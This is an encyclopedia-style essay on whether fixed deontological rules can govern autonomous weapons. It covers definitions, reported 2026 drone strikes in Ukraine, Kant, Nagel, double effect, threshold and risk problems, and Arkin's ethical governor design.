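# Deontological ethics for military AI: fixed moral rules in autonomous weapons and who writes them

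## Rule-based ethics and autonomous weapons

Deontological ethics is a family of moral theories that hold some acts to be wrong, and others obligatory, even when another choice would have better results. Philosophers developed these theories for human beings, who can remember a rule, understand the reason for it and notice when it applies. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anyone who wants moral rules to govern such a weapon has to settle them before it is activated, because no person will apply them afterwards. Engineers, military lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether rules set in advance can work, and whether they would be enough if they did.

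### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition comes almost word for word from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a very similar one. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

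The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who switched it on therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

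An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. An anti-personnel mine qualifies because it explodes when someone steps on it, as the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde says in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and Sari (2026) notes that it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and with an operator watching who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that armies are now loosening those limits by using AI in the targeting process and drones that search for targets over a wide area.

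A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, although news reports often confuse the two. Its pilot may be a thousand kilometres away, but still watches the video, picks the target and fires. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that navigates by itself, or that locks on to a target its operator has already chosen, is still not an autonomous weapon. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes machine guns from the Ukrainian company DevDroid that use AI to track targets while a person controls the gun remotely. Software that only recommends targets, known as a decision-support system, also falls outside the ICRC's definition, provided that a human makes the decision. An officer who approves a long list of recommendations in a few seconds may be deciding very little, but that objection concerns the officer's role rather than the weapon's.

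The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that is hard to classify under this definition. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is no longer clear that an operator selected the ones they hit. A weapon's classification depends on its orders as well as its engineering. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said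 in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. If the same drone were ordered to attack without waiting for that decision, it would be an autonomous weapon.

### Reported uses in combat

Two attacks in the war in Ukraine have made the subject a practical one. *New Scientist* reported the earlier attack on 10 June 2026. Its source described a test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). At least two Russian soldiers died, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is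 Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

The claim comes only from the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that, by Kokhanovskyy's own account, the operators had no connection to the drones and could see no video from them. Outsiders may therefore have few records to check. Even if the claim is true, this may not be the first case. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call the drone fully autonomous, though its manufacturer disputes that.

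The evidence for the other attack is stronger. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old university student and two men, aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported in August that an AI system alone had guided the drone that killed them. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence for an independent Russian news outlet. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to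 hold its course and the code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

According to the investigators, drone experts and officials who supplied the account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and the drone selects its final target, such as propane tanks, as it approaches. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that in this case the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The sources are all Ukrainian, and the wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from other drones of the same type. Still, a missing antenna and readable code are much harder to dismiss than a single interview.

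Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous if a match with a general profile triggers its strike. The Zaporizhzhia drone therefore counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous: a human chose the gas station, but nobody chose the particular object the drone would strike. For Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the moral difficulty is that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim."

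### Deontology and consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its results. Suppose a commander could end a siege a month early by bombing a hospital, and fewer people would die in all. A consequentialist has to weigh the lives on each side and the long-run damage from teaching armies that hospitals are fair targets, and would judge the bombing right if the total still favoured it. Most deontologists would say that killing the patients deliberately is wrong even then. Philosophers call a moral rule that forbids an act even when it would have better results a constraint. Virtue ethics, the other large tradition, begins with character and asks what a just, brave or merciful person would do.

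Deontologists and consequentialists can end up giving a machine the same instructions. A consequentialist who distrusts a drone's ability to predict results may well want it to follow a strict rule against hitting hospitals, because strict rules turn out better on average. The two differ in their reasons for the rule, and therefore in how they would judge a case where following it leads to disaster.

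Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist, set out a supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* of 1785. "Categorical" means that it binds people whatever they want. Kant gave it several formulations, and two matter most for weapons.

Under the formula of universal law, a person should act only on rules he or she could will everyone to follow. A commander who fakes a surrender to set up an ambush fails this test, because if all commanders did so, nobody would accept a surrender and the trick would stop working.

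Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating a person merely as a means. Soldiers violate it when they force captured villagers to walk in front of them as a shield against bullets. The objection that death by machine violates human dignity draws on this formula.

Kant addressed both formulas to beings who act for reasons and can ask whether a reason is good enough. A drone that compares camera images with a stored profile does neither. A weapon might behave as a Kantian rule requires, but not out of respect for the rule. So if the categorical imperative applies to autonomous weapons, it applies to the people who design them, write their rules and send them out.

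### The law of war and rules of engagement

Soldiers already work under fixed rules. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. States have built it through custom and treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it covers AI as it covers any other means of fighting. Three principles of this law come up in almost every argument about autonomous weapons.

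The rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objects, never on civilians. It is harder to apply than to state because people and objects can gain or lose protection. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection for as long as that lasts, while a fighter who is wounded or surrenders gains it. A school loses its protection if, for example, an artillery unit moves in. The ICRC argues that judgements about who and what is protected depend on context and values, and that nobody can reduce them entirely to a quantitative formula. A warship is an easy case because it is a military object by nature and will still be one an hour after the weapon's launch.

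The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It applies even when the target is lawful. Destroying a large ammunition depot may justify a risk to one nearby house, but killing a lone sniper on the roof of a full apartment block would not justify destroying the building. The law does not specify how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so commanders have to judge.

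Military necessity permits the force required for a legitimate military purpose, unless the law otherwise forbids it. It therefore rules out pointless destruction. It does not justify acts the law forbids, so a commander may not shoot prisoners even if doing so would be very useful.

The law of war mixes two kinds of moral reasoning. The principle of distinction looks like a deontological constraint, since no military gain makes it lawful to aim at civilians. Proportionality requires weighing expected results, as consequentialists recommend, but only for attacks that have already passed the test of distinction. A machine that obeyed the law of war would need to follow the constraint and do the weighing.

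Rules of engagement are orders, subordinate to the law, in which a state or command sets out when its forces may, must or must not use force. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter. A command might require two independent sightings before any strike, or forbid fire near a hospital even at a lawful target, because it fears political backlash or wants to keep the population's goodwill. These orders change between missions, and governments usually keep the details secret. For an autonomous weapon, they would have to take the form of settings or code.

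### Two questions about rules

A moral rule for autonomous weapons can govern how the weapon behaves in the field, or it can forbid people to use the weapon at all, however well it behaves. Engineering proposals deal with the first kind of rule. One is the ethical governor, a software module that blocks an attack if the attack would break a stored rule. The United Nations and the ICRC addressed the second kind in August 2026, when they warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

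Whether an autonomous weapon can follow moral rules well enough is a separate question from whether any machine should be allowed to kill. Someone could believe that a machine would tell civilians from fighters more reliably than a frightened 19-year-old soldier and still hold that no machine should kill a human being. A person with no objection in principle could still reject every existing autonomous weapon because its rules are too crude.

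The ICRC has argued for limits on both legal and moral grounds. In a 2026 paper that leaves ethics outside its scope, it argues that commanders must judge, before they activate a weapon, whether every strike it might make will be lawful. People change status and behaviour too quickly for anyone to do that, so the ICRC concludes that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It had made the moral case earlier, after a meeting with independent experts in August 2017. On this view, what the person who activates the weapon intends must be closely connected to what the particular attack does, and it is not enough that humans built the weapon and switched it on. The concern is greatest when the targets are people. Better sensors and software might answer part of the legal argument, but they would do much less to answer the moral one, which would apply even to a weapon that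 never made a mistake.

The two Ukrainian cases call for different rules. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the drones near Chasiv Yar targeted soldiers, and a ban on machines that target humans would have covered them. According to investigators, the Zaporizhzhia drone was searching for propane tanks, so the same ban would not have prevented the three deaths it caused. Preventing them would have required a rule such as the ICRC's proposal to confine all other autonomous weapons to places where no civilians are present.

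Governing autonomous weapons by moral rules raises three problems. The first is what the rules should say, and whether anyone can state them fully enough in advance for a machine to apply. The second is who should write them. Some engineer, company, commander or government has to, and it is not obvious what would entitle any of them to decide for the people the weapon may kill. The third is that nations disagree. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, delegates made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons and agreed only to more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

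## What it means for a rule to ignore consequences

A programmer could instruct a weapon to keep civilian deaths as low as possible, or instruct it never to attack a civilian. The two instructions usually lead to the same behaviour, but they conflict when attacking one civilian would save several others. Only the second is a constraint, because it forbids the attack even in that case.

### Refraining from killing and preventing it

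Suppose a militia is about to shoot five villagers. A drone is overhead but has no clear shot at the gunmen. It could kill the militia leader's teenage son, who is at home a few streets away and takes no part in the fighting. The gunmen would then abandon the execution and run to the house. Software designed to minimise deliberate killings of civilians, whoever commits them, would fire, because one civilian would die instead of five, but software that obeyed a constraint against attacking civilians would not.

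The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) that each person has to obey a norm of this kind, but nobody has to maximise how often people in general obey it. Philosophers call such a duty agent-relative. It gives the drone's commander a reason not to kill the boy, without giving him an equally strong reason to stop the militia's killings. It also limits what he may do to prevent his own future violations. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) that a person who accepts a constraint against lying may not tell one lie now, even to get out of a situation in which he would tell five equally bad ones. So the commander could not justify the strike by showing that his own troops would otherwise murder five villagers.

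Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes treat the requirements of the law of war as goals rather than constraints. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins describe distinction and proportionality as valuable goals in wartime, and acknowledge that this choice is idiosyncratic. It helps them isolate objections that would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly. But an engineer who took this description literally might design a drone to pursue these goals without treating them as constraints, and so build the one that kills the boy.

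Critics find the constraint paradoxical. If deliberately killing a civilian is so terrible, five such killings must be worse than one, and a rule against them seems odd if following it leads to more of them. Some deontologists reply that wrongs to different people do not add up, since nobody suffers all five deaths. But then harms would not add up either, and a rescuer would have no reason to save five drowning people rather than one. Others accept that the numbers matter but hold that a genuine norm excludes some reasons from consideration, much as a court excludes a confession that police obtained by beating, however convincing it is. Alexander and Moore think this idea, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, still needs a good deal of defence, and they consider the paradox perhaps the most prominent weakness of deontology.

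### Nagel and the doctrine of double effect

During the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain in *War and Massacre* (1972) why soldiers should accept such a rule. He used "absolutism" for the view that certain acts are wrong whatever they achieve. An absolutist still tries to bring about good results and avoid bad ones, but only by means that the prohibitions leave open. Murder, which for Nagel includes the deliberate killing of civilians, prisoners and medical staff, is always prohibited. A soldier must refrain from it whatever he has to sacrifice, but he does not have to make every possible sacrifice to stop others from committing it.

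Nagel starts from the idea that hostility is a relation between persons, so something about the person under attack has to justify it. If a man is throwing grenades at your position, shooting him is a response to the threat he poses. You might also stop him by machine-gunning his wife and children, who are standing nearby, and capturing him while he is distracted, but that would be attacking people who threaten nobody to get at someone who does. The militia leader's son is in the same position as the grenade-thrower's family.

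The principle also helps to decide who may be attacked in a war. Nagel uses "innocent" to mean currently harmless, whatever a person deserves. A soldier may therefore fire on a reluctant conscript who is driving a tank towards him, but not on a hairdresser who supports her government's crimes. People who supply an army with weapons contribute to the threat it poses, but farmers who feed it are not legitimate targets, because they serve needs that soldiers have as human beings. Nagel extends the idea to the manner of attack, and condemns poison and dum-dum bullets because they injure the man far more than is needed to stop the soldier. Robert Sparrow has since used this idea of a relation between attacker and target to argue against autonomous weapons.

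Nagel rejects the common complaint that absolutists care more about their own moral purity than about other people's lives. He argues that a murder can only stain a person's integrity if murder is already wrong, so a wish to stay pure cannot be what makes it wrong. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't explain why the wrong done to one victim should count for more than the lives of five. To explain that, Nagel tentatively suggests that an attacker must be able to justify the act to the victim in particular. A rescuer can tell a drowning man that she has to leave him to save the others, but a torturer can offer a prisoner no similar justification. Nagel concedes that this argument does not go very far, since a consequentialist would be willing to justify the torture to the prisoner by citing the lives it would save.

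A ban on causing any civilian death would be much too broad. It would rule out nearly every attack in a town, and it would leave a commander no permissible choice when some civilians will die whatever the commander does. Catholic theologians dealt with the problem through the doctrine of double effect, which separates intended harm from harm that is only foreseen.

Suppose a commander wants to bomb a munitions factory with a family living next door. She first asks whether the attack would be permissible if nobody lived nearby, and it would. She then asks whether she wants the family dead, either for its own sake or as a means to her goal. She can check this by imagining that the family is away for the week. The attack would still destroy the factory, so the deaths are a side effect. A commander who bombs housing to terrify the enemy into surrender fails this check, because bombing empty houses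 would not frighten anyone. Finally, she asks whether the expected harm is too great for her objective to justify. She weighs consequences only at this last step, and a good result cannot justify a plan that failed an earlier one.

The answers depend heavily on how people describe the act. Nagel imagines a village of a hundred people, about twenty of them guerrillas, and a commander who bombs it from the air. It seems obvious that the commander is killing the hundred as a means of killing the twenty, but he could reply that his means was to bomb the area where the guerrillas were, and that the other eighty deaths were a side effect. Nagel does not think the doctrine can settle this. He relies instead on a plainer distinction between what we do to people and what merely happens to them as a result of what we do, and holds that anyone who bombs the village slaughters the civilians in it. Most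 readers will probably agree about the village, but this distinction is no easier to write as a rule.

The doctrine is even harder to apply to a machine, because it tests intentions. Skerker and colleagues doubt that any foreseeable weapon could act for reasons, whether right or wrong. The intentions that matter are those of the people who send it. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, investigators could tell which kinds of target the drone's software recognised, but a planner could have used the same stored images either to destroy fuel or to frighten the city. A rule for software therefore has to replace intention with something that sensors can measure, such as the object the weapon is aiming at.

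### Which rules of war allow weighing

The ban on attacking people who surrender is one of the rules closest to an absolute constraint. Additional Protocol I of 1977 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as having surrendered or as too badly wounded to fight. The attacker may not weigh military advantage against this protection. A patrol deep in enemy territory that captures a soldier and cannot take him along has to release him, even though he may give away its position. A soldier loses the protection if he starts fighting again or tries to escape. The bans on torture, taking hostages and ordering that there be no survivors also apply regardless of the consequences.

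Other rules contain exceptions but still do not require anyone to compare results. A hospital loses its protection if fighters use it to harm the enemy, generally after a warning has been ignored. The exception depends on the conduct of the people inside, not on how much an attacker would gain. Some deontologists think all true moral norms have this form, so that "do not kill the innocent" is shorthand for a much longer rule with its exceptions written in. Alexander and Moore report that many philosophers find this too convenient, because it lets a theorist add an exception whenever a hard case turns up. A long rule of this sort would be laborious to program, but it would not require the software to put a value on winning.

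Proportionality requires comparing outcomes, because someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. The duty to take precautions also involves such a comparison, since a commander with a choice of similar targets should attack the one that puts civilians in least danger.

A lawful weapon can therefore ignore consequences only up to a point. No expected gain may change whom it aims at, but its software must still predict the immediate effects of an attack, because determining whether a missile will hit a surrendering soldier requires working out where it will land. Proportionality also requires weighing expected harm to civilians, though a commander can do most of this in advance by confining the weapon to a place where civilians are unlikely to be, such as a stretch of open sea. There is then little to weigh as long as that prediction holds.

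In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) similarly put duties and rights first in the wider debate, and let consequences decide only where no duty or right applies. They use this ordering to argue for prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons while allowing some defensive systems that fire only at objects.

### Thresholds and the charge of arbitrariness

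Absolute constraints are hardest to defend when keeping them would be catastrophic. Kant accepted that justice should be done even if the world perished. Nagel was slightly less firm, allowing that a person may have no choice but to do something terrible when refusing would almost certainly lead to overwhelming harm. He insisted that this does not make the act right, and that people may sometimes face a "moral blind alley" in which every option is wrong. That may be true to the experience of people who have faced such choices, but it doesn't tell a programmer which option the software should take.

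Threshold deontologists hold that a moral constraint stops applying when the consequences of obeying it would be bad enough. Moore is the best-known defender of this view, and *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) criticizes it. On Moore's account, nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough lives are at stake, the act becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. Some versions set the same threshold for every constraint, while others set a lower one for minor wrongs than for murder.

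Alexander objects that deontology gives no basis for setting the threshold at, say, a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Any exact figure also has strange effects near the line. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But someone could lead one more person into danger, bring the total to 1,000, and then kill the innocent person and rescue everyone, including the newcomer. It is also unclear how to reason once the total passes the threshold. If ordinary consequentialist arithmetic took over completely, killing 999 people to save 1,000 would be permissible.

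Alexander had called the threshold an alien addition whose only purpose was to save the theory from counterexamples. Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd, that the more stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to kill is more stringent below it, and the duty to avert the disaster is more stringent above it. This is a reasonable defence against that objection, but it doesn't supply a number for the threshold, and it brings the view closer to consequentialism. In the encyclopedia, Alexander and Moore acknowledge that the sliding-scale version may lead to the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does personally.

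A human officer can resolve never to attack civilians except to avert a catastrophe, and trust herself to recognise one without setting a number. A program that compares an estimate of lives at risk with a limit needs an actual figure, and whoever sets it at 1,000 also decides what the program does at 999. If a developer instead trains the software on examples without writing down a figure, the system will still start to permit such attacks at some point, but nobody will have chosen that point. An officer could also abuse the limit by entering a higher estimate to get a forbidden strike approved.

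It is probably safer to leave the override out. Even designers who are threshold deontologists could program a weapon with an absolute ban on attacking civilians and leave any exceptions to people. Little would be lost, because a drone searching a few square kilometres will hardly ever have good evidence that a thousand lives depend on its next strike.

### Absolute rules under risk

The examples so far have assumed that everyone knows who the civilians are, but no camera can establish beyond doubt that a man carrying a long object is a fighter. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what an absolutist could say about an act that might violate a constraint. If any chance of a violation were enough to forbid the act, soldiers could never fire, and it would be hard to justify driving a car. If the constraint applied only when a violation was certain, it would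 almost never apply. The remaining option is to set a probability of violation above which the act is forbidden whatever its benefits, and below which good results can justify it.

Double effect does not remove the need for a limit. A pilot may be sure that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if his bombs kill some. But if he deliberately fires at a particular person who turns out to be a farmer, the farmer's death is not a side effect, because the pilot meant to kill that person and was wrong about who he was. Huemer argues that the doctrine therefore needs a threshold for how probable it must be that a person is innocent before attacking them is forbidden.

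The best-known argument against any such limit comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), they imagine two skiers on different paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save each group. An absolutist believes that she ought to kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who endangers others unknowingly, and she cannot tell which the skiers are. Suppose her limit is a 5% risk, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware of the danger. She may then shoot either skier, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so it seems that she may not shoot both.

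She might insist on judging each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that she can hit both skiers with a single bullet. That would be one act with a risk of 7.84%, so her rule would forbid it but allow her to kill the same two skiers with two bullets.

With autonomous weapons the numbers grow quickly. Take a rule that permits an attack only if the probability that the target is a fighter is at least 99%, and suppose that every target just meets it. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 attacks hit no civilian is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of hitting at least one is therefore about 63%:

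1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose a rule permits attacks that each carry an independent 1% chance of mistaking a civilian for a legitimate target and hitting them. The chance of at least one such mistake passes one half at the 69th attack and 99% before the 500th. Every attack complies with the rule, yet a commander who ordered 100 should expect, on average, to hit one civilian this way. These figures don't include bystanders.

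Drones running the same software may not make mistakes independently. A hundred of them may all mistake a shepherd's staff for a rifle. If each has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian, the chance that at least one does so is 63% when their errors are independent, but only 1% when they all err together or not at all. The average number of civilians hit is one in both cases. Drones that err together would therefore more easily meet a limit on the chance of at least one mistake, even though they could hit 100 civilians at once.

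One way to defend the rule is to consider the risk to each person separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* attributes this reply to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who argue that a constraint of this kind protects individuals, so the test is whether any one of them faces too high a risk. Each of the 100 targets has only a 1% chance of being a civilian under wrongful attack, so the series is as acceptable as each mission in it. This fits the deontological idea that a wrong must be done to somebody. But if each of 100 missions carried an independent 1% chance of mistaking the same farmhouse for a command post, the family inside would face the full 63% risk of being wrongly attacked.

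Huemer gives a more damaging case. A soldier in a just war follows a rule against imposing more than a 10% risk on any individual. He can end the fighting either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it, which would kill a million civilians. No resident of any city faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule permits destroying the city but forbids shooting the brother. The risk to each individual matters, but a rule based only on that risk can allow an attack that is certain to kill civilians.

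Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately, and he tries to show that a limit on the risk of violating a constraint need not be arbitrary. In simple cases, he argues, an act is ruled out once the chance that it violates a constraint reaches 50%, because the safe alternative is then at least as likely to reach any given level of moral acceptability, and more likely to reach some. He concedes that this is far too lax for grave matters, since no judge should sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. The argument sets only a minimum standard, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to require 99% or 99.9% confidence that an act violates no constraint.

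Tarsney also presents a difficult case for his own side. A person may presumably run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do the same, and so may one person on a thousand occasions, or all at once, or by pressing a master button that triggers all thousand acts. Together, the thousand acts have about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person, and it is a short step from there to killing ten known people in order to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object at the step where a thousand separate choices become a single one. On that view, if each of 100 drones carries a 1% risk of killing an innocent person, a commander who can call off each drone individually makes 100 permissible choices, while one who can only release the whole swarm makes a single choice with a 63% risk of killing at least one.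 Tarsney admits that such distinctions are counterintuitive. This one at least has a practical basis with drones, because a commander with individual control can act on late information about a single target.

A military could instead limit the risk across a whole campaign. Keeping it to 1% over 100 attacks would require about 99.99% certainty about each target. Huemer objects that a cumulative limit would abolish criminal courts, since even a very careful system will convict some innocent people over millions of trials. He also objects that the standard for today's defendant would depend on how many people other juries had already convicted. The second objection applies to war too, since a drone team might have to hold fire in October because other teams had used up the allowance in September. The first applies less well. The encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty quotes the philosopher Sven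 Ove Hansson's principle that a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. Most citizens benefit from having courts, but a civilian living beneath an enemy's drones usually gets no such benefit, unless the alternative is something less accurate, such as artillery.

Huemer gives up absolute constraints and counts a serious wrong as a large but finite harm, multiplied by its probability. Other philosophers keep the constraint absolute when the wrong is certain by capping the value of good results. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never count for more than 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts for minus 1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing, but a risk of up to 10% might be worth taking. An attack with a 1% risk counts for minus 10, so if the penalties add up over a campaign,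 ten such attacks cancel the most that saving lives could ever count for. This method therefore sets a point at which to stop, which a test applied to one target at a time does not, but somebody has to choose both figures.

The law of war does not set the certainty thresholds used in targeting software. Additional Protocol I tells attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough, so whoever sets the thresholds must decide that for each attack. If that person sets no limit for a series of attacks, the rules allow a launch of 100 drones, or 500, each attacking at 99% certainty.

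## Building the rules into the weapon

The ethical governor is the fullest design for software that applies such thresholds together with the law of war. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with money from the US Army Research Office, and described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the project ended around 2010 and that his team built a prototype to prove the concept rather than a system for armies to field.

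Arkin wanted to reduce civilian deaths. In a published reply to critics, he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argues that scientists should use technology to lower it. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* summarises his standard for autonomous weapons as doing better than the average human soldier, who may shoot out of fear, exhaustion or anger.

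### How the ethical governor works

A robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a convoy. The governor sits between that software and the weapon, and lets the action through, replaces it with a permissible one, or blocks it. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as largely a "bolt-on component", which engineers could attach to an existing robot. The name comes from the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep it within safe limits.

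A recognition system first labels each object the sensors pick up, for instance as a combatant, and gives the label a certainty score. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold for that score. If the score is below the threshold, the robot may not attack the object, but it can manoeuvre for a better look. If the score reaches the threshold, the software adds the statement "target discriminated" to a list of evidence. The list might also state that the target is near a hospital or inside a kill zone (an area where commanders have authorised attacks). The software rebuilds the list every time the robot proposes to fire.

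The governor compares this evidence with two stores of rules. One holds prohibitions from the law of war, which stay the same from mission to mission. The other holds the current rules of engagement, which can forbid the robot to fire or oblige it to. Each rule has a description in plain language, for the operator, and a logical condition, for the software. The software then works through five questions:

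1. Has a human authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need?
2. Does the target's certainty score reach the threshold?
3. Are the conditions of all the prohibitions false?
4. Is the condition of at least one obligation to fire true?
5. Can the robot find a weapon and a firing position that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of harm to civilians and their property?

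The robot fires only if every answer is yes. The prohibitions are absolute only for the software, however. Arkin told Hyman, a technology journalist, that operators could override a block, but the system would then send military lawyers a message for later review.

The fourth question makes the robot more restrained than the law requires. A soldier may fire at any lawful target, but the robot fires only at targets its orders tell it to attack. When an order applies and the other answers are yes, the robot always fires and cannot decide, as a soldier can, to spare a man it could lawfully shoot.

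To answer the fifth question, the prototype started with its most effective weapon and tried every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discarded any position where the blast would break a prohibition, estimated the casualties and damage for the rest, and kept the least harmful. If even that position would do too much harm, it tried a less powerful weapon, and it held fire if it ran out of weapons. The procedure reduces harm but doesn't always find the least harmful attack, because it never considers a less powerful weapon once a more powerful one has passed.

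### One target, three outcomes

Suppose a drone's recognition system is 0.93 certain that some vehicles are an enemy convoy, above the threshold of 0.90. The convoy has stopped inside the kill zone, where the rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack enemy convoys, but it is 100 metres from a museum. Whoever prepared the mission marked the museum as cultural property on the map and counted anything within 200 metres as close to it. The governor applies the prohibition on attacking targets close to cultural property, so it blocks the attack and tells the operator which rule stopped it. If the same person had chosen 50 metres, this rule would not have blocked the attack.

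The convoy then drives on to an empty stretch of road a kilometre away. The drone fires because no prohibition applies there, the commander has ordered attacks on convoys, and the software predicts no civilian harm. Without that order, the drone would have held fire.

If the commander had set the threshold at 0.95, the drone would not be allowed to attack, even though the vehicles, the road and the score of 0.93 are the same. If the score is accurate, about seven in every hundred targets with that score are not enemy convoys. The commander accepts that error rate by choosing 0.90 rather than 0.95. The rule against attacking civilians is worded the same way in all three cases.

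### The simulated funeral and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The simulated drone's control software tried to attack every enemy target it recognised, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, which the team based loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital and found one for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings. It allowed the attack from that position, although the people in the taxi were still at risk of death.

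These tests show that the software could apply its rules in the right order and explain a refusal, but they give little evidence of how it would perform over a real town. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information from the start. The drone did not have to work out from a video image that it was looking at a cemetery, or that the people there were soldiers. The team also made up the figures for each weapon's blast radius and effectiveness.

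### A partly deontological design

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they combined two moral theories. The prohibitions are deontological and, as in the law of war, come first. The choice of weapon and position is utilitarian, based on the total harm. Once an attack has passed the prohibitions, the system treats the deaths of the people in the taxi as harm to keep low. Arkin's team went slightly further than the law by adopting the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely to avoid intending them.

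Even the deontological part changes when a programmer turns it into code. The written rule on cultural property forbids attacking museums, religious buildings and similar sites. The coded rule forbids an attack whenever a recognised target is close to one of these sites. The software has to use distance because sensors cannot detect an attacker's intention. This makes the coded rule stricter, since it also protects a tank beside a museum.

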